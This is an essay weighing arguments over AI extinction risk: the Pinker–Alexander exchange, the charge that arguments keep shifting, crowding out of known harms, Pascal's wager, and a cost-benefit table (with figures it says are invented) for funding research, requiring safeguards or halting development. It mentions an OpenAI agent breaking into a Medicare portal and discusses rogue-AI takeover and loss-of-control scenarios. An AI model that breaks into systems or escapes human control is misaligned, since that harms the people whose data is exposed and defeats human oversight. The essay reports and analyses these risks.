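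He is right about the word, which covers chess engines and translation apps as well as anything that might threaten humanity. But a hazard can be fairly specific without being a scenario. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes the hazard as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities and pursues the wrong goals. Its case has five steps: AI progress doesn't stop at the human level, such systems are very likely to have goals, the goals are very likely to be wrong, building such systems would be lethally dangerous, and a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent the catastrophe. None of these steps specifies a weapon. A critic can still dispute each one, and a government can tell roughly which systems it would have to regulate, though it might struggle to measure whether a particular system was one of them.

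The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks both individual scenarios and a premise they share in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which he wrote after declining the blogger's challenge to a public debate. He calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", beginning with the paper clip maker, but this objection does not rule out the rest. He also argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can keep increasing until it amounts to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

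This objection is much better than the one about paper clips, because it applies to every scenario in which a system becomes superintelligent within months and outwits everyone. It is weaker against scenarios of misuse or a gradual loss of influence, because neither requires a system that is good at everything.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that AI will eventually pass humans. He expects progress to level off at some point but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

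The evidence favours Alexander on whether AI will keep improving. In 2022 critics could point out that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, but by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alexander's reply doesn't remove the need for experiments, though, and these take time however clever the experimenter is. It also covers only the first part of the case for a takeover, since a system more intelligent than people might not have aims opposed to theirs.

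Gowers (2026) originally planned *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* as an essay about the taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, which includes examples of how everyone might die. After reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote mostly about the book's general arguments instead.

### When the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't

Another objection is that the list grew as people replaced their reasons for worrying about AI. If they kept the same conclusion while their reasons changed, the original reasons may never have been why they believed it. Around 2014, the usual scenario was that one AI system would suddenly improve itself and take over the world. By the end of that decade, many worried people put more weight on competition between companies, misuse or a slow loss of control. Tom Adamczewski drew attention to this shift in 2019, and the researcher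 Ben Garfinkel had similar doubts.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, with 6% from a sudden takeover and 4% from everything else. A critic then convinces this person that a sudden takeover is impossible. Under the rules of probability, the estimate should fall to about 4%, and it should return to 10% only if the person learns something new about the other pathways. Someone whose estimate never moves from 10% probably chose the number before considering the pathways.

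The test applies to individuals, though, and the newer arguments often came from different people. Adam Bales, for example, deliberately built his case without the premises that sceptics find hardest to accept. Someone who never believed in a sudden takeover, but began to worry after studying competition between companies, has no failed prediction to explain. That person's view counts at least in part as new support, though it would count for more if researchers in this field worked more independently, since they read each other's work and acknowledge each other's help.

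Some of the reasons that seem new are also older. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said in a 2017 podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) uses this and other evidence against the claim that the companies talk about doom to sell products or win favourable rules. Amodei discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million when he left OpenAI.

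This is strong evidence against a commercial plot, but much weaker evidence against the worry about shifting arguments. People can become attached to a belief without being paid for it, for example because they have publicly warned of disaster since 2013 and would find it embarrassing to stop.

Sceptics have motives too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Gowers admits that part of him resisted thinking hard about the subject because he feared it would leave him with moral duties he didn't want. He compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian.

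The same test also applies to sceptics. If their estimate of the risk is low partly because AI can't do simple sums, it should rise when AI learns to do them. Alexander accuses Pinker of failing this test repeatedly since 2019, by doubting at each stage that AI would get much better. Alexander is an opponent of Pinker's, and Pinker's view of intelligence as a set of separate skills never rested only on AI's failure at sums. But a belief that AI would stay roughly as capable as it was in 2022 has proved less accurate than most of the predictions in *AI 2027*.

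### Known harms and limited attention

Richards and colleagues make the fullest case that talk of extinction crowds out other problems. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people tend to worry about whatever others are worrying about, so calling extinction a global priority takes effort away from surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and other harms that researchers have already documented. They argue that concentrating on extinction can get in the way of dealing with these known harms, but that dealing with them doesn't make extinction harder to prevent.

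Others have made similar complaints. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warned in 2023 that mediocre AI could be dangerous if enough people relied on it. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman argues this shows that the real danger is mundane, and that AI laboratories are making it worse by fixating on "a coming machine god".

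The amount of crowding out depends on the harm. The controls that would keep an agent out of a Medicare portal would also obstruct the early steps of a rogue AI scenario, so one budget could serve both purposes. But the remedies for biased hiring software or lost jobs have little in common with preventing a takeover. It also seems doubtful that the crowding out runs only one way. If attention is limited, a regulator who spends the year on hiring software has less time for rogue AI, and vice versa. Richards and colleagues concede that alarming talk of superintelligence has made the public and politicians pay more attention to AI safety.

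Those who favor waiting also argue that people would see the danger coming. AI systems depend on humans for electricity, chips, mining and shipping. Before a system could do without us, someone would have to automate all of these, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. Pinker also treats this dependence as protection, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that sums up his exchange with Alexander in Rand's voice. Alexander answers that people will hand over power themselves.

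The checkpoints are real, and they make a takeover next year much less plausible. But they protect people only if somebody is watching and is willing to stop. In Critch's story, companies automate one another out of human control, and they pass every checkpoint without stopping because each step is profitable. Checkpoints also require somebody to decide beforehand what to look for and how to respond, which is a reason to spend some money now.

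In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the proper answer to Coxon and Hubinger "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He says the AI industry has set the terms of debate by promoting the idea that brilliant men are creating something too powerful for anyone else to understand. Journalists, in his account, then assumed that the people who build the technology must know best.

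Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on wars, economies or epidemics. But Butler and Turing described machines taking control long before there was an AI industry, and people in the industry disagree about the risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the four people who wrote that the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority, was a vice president at Google. Even if companies chose the subject for their own benefit, that would not show that the risk is small.

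### Eight million expected lives

Critics also worry that once a disaster is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it can justify anything. Richards and colleagues compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss. They point out that people don't reason this way in practice. Governments spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike that could wipe out humanity, because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

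Gowers provides a sum with finite numbers. After receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Tsimerman gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed to join its scientific advisory panel, mainly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million:

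0.001 × 8.3 billion people = 8.3 million

The multiplication is correct, but it depends on several assumptions. The 0.1% has to be a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the result would be 830,000. The total includes only people alive now, which makes it too low if future people matter. It also depends on extinction coming soon, because most of today's adults will have died of something else by 2100.

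The largest assumption is that mathematicians can lower the risk by that much, which nobody has shown. If their work has only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, and otherwise has no effect, the expected number falls to 83,000. That would still be a remarkable result for one institute. But Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term, so the calculation can't show that mathematics is the best use of anyone's time.

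Pascal's problem appears when both the effect and the evidence for it become very small. Suppose ten quadrillion people might live in the future, and somebody claims that their hobby lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. The expected benefit would be 10,000 lives, but there is just as much reason to think that the hobby raises the risk by the same amount. Without evidence about which it does, the two possibilities cancel out, and the government has no reason to pay for the hobby on these grounds.

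A small risk is different from a small effect on a risk. Estimates of 1% or 5% aren't Pascalian, because people routinely buy insurance against smaller risks. An individual project might still have so little chance of changing the outcome that nobody should fund it. Richards and colleagues can reasonably compare AI with asteroids because they consider extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely. Someone who puts the probability at 5% will find the comparison unconvincing, but their disagreement is about the probability, as Chappell suspected, and not about how to treat small risks.

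The economist Charles Jones (2025) leaves future generations out of his calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He starts with the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

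His calculation doesn't depend on a specific scenario, because a death counts the same whatever its cause, but it does require effective measures. People could see infections fall when they stayed at home, but nobody can yet see whether government spending reduces the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Research, safeguards and a halt

"Priority" can mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban, and these need very different amounts of evidence. The table uses Jones's valuation of $100,000 per percentage point, but the costs and effects are invented. The last column shows how high the total risk must be for each decision to be worth its cost.

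| Decision | Cost per person | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the total risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | $10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Require safeguards | $500 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Halt development | $30,000 | 50% | 0.6% |

Given these costs, the median superforecaster (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) in the 2022 tournament should both fund the research and require the safeguards, and would disagree only about the halt.

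**Funding research** requires little more than a belief that the risk isn't negligible. Chappell thinks that even a 1% chance of disaster warrants research and precaution, but doesn't say exactly which precautions. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which 72% wanted more priority for safety research, and Richards and colleagues agree that some of this work is worthwhile. Research can also show whether the more expensive decisions make sense, which the table doesn't include as a benefit. Here, the long list of pathways is useful mainly for deciding what to study.

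**Requiring safeguards** takes more knowledge, mostly about the safeguards. A regulator has to know which pathways a rule affects, what it costs and whether it makes another pathway worse, but doesn't need to know whether the total risk is 1% or 10%. This may explain why Pinker and Alexander agree more on policy than on probability. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) is incredulous that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". But according to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

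Robbins mentions legal liability among Pinker's safeguards and limits on computing power among Alexander's. Liability is suited to harms that leave survivors who can sue. It could also prevent some larger disasters if fear of lawsuits over small accidents made companies fix a fault that could cause both. It would not deter a company that expected no small accidents before a disaster. Limits on computing power could slow the development of the strongest systems, whatever those systems might do, but everyone would lose some of the benefits.

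**Halting development** needs the most precise estimates, because it would sacrifice so much and its effect is so uncertain. If other countries carried on and the halt removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, the total risk would have to be above 6% to justify it. If the halt let a more careless developer take the lead, it could increase the risk, and it would then be unjustified however high the total risk was.

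Bensinger and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. If the risk is 90%, a halt costing $30,000 a person would be worth it even if it removed only 1/300 of that risk. Unlike the case for research, their case for a halt therefore depends on defending a very high probability of extinction.

The pathways also matter more for a halt than for research, because they affect what has to stop. A ban on training stronger models could prevent a takeover by a future system, but it would not stop a cult that already had a model good enough to help it make a virus.
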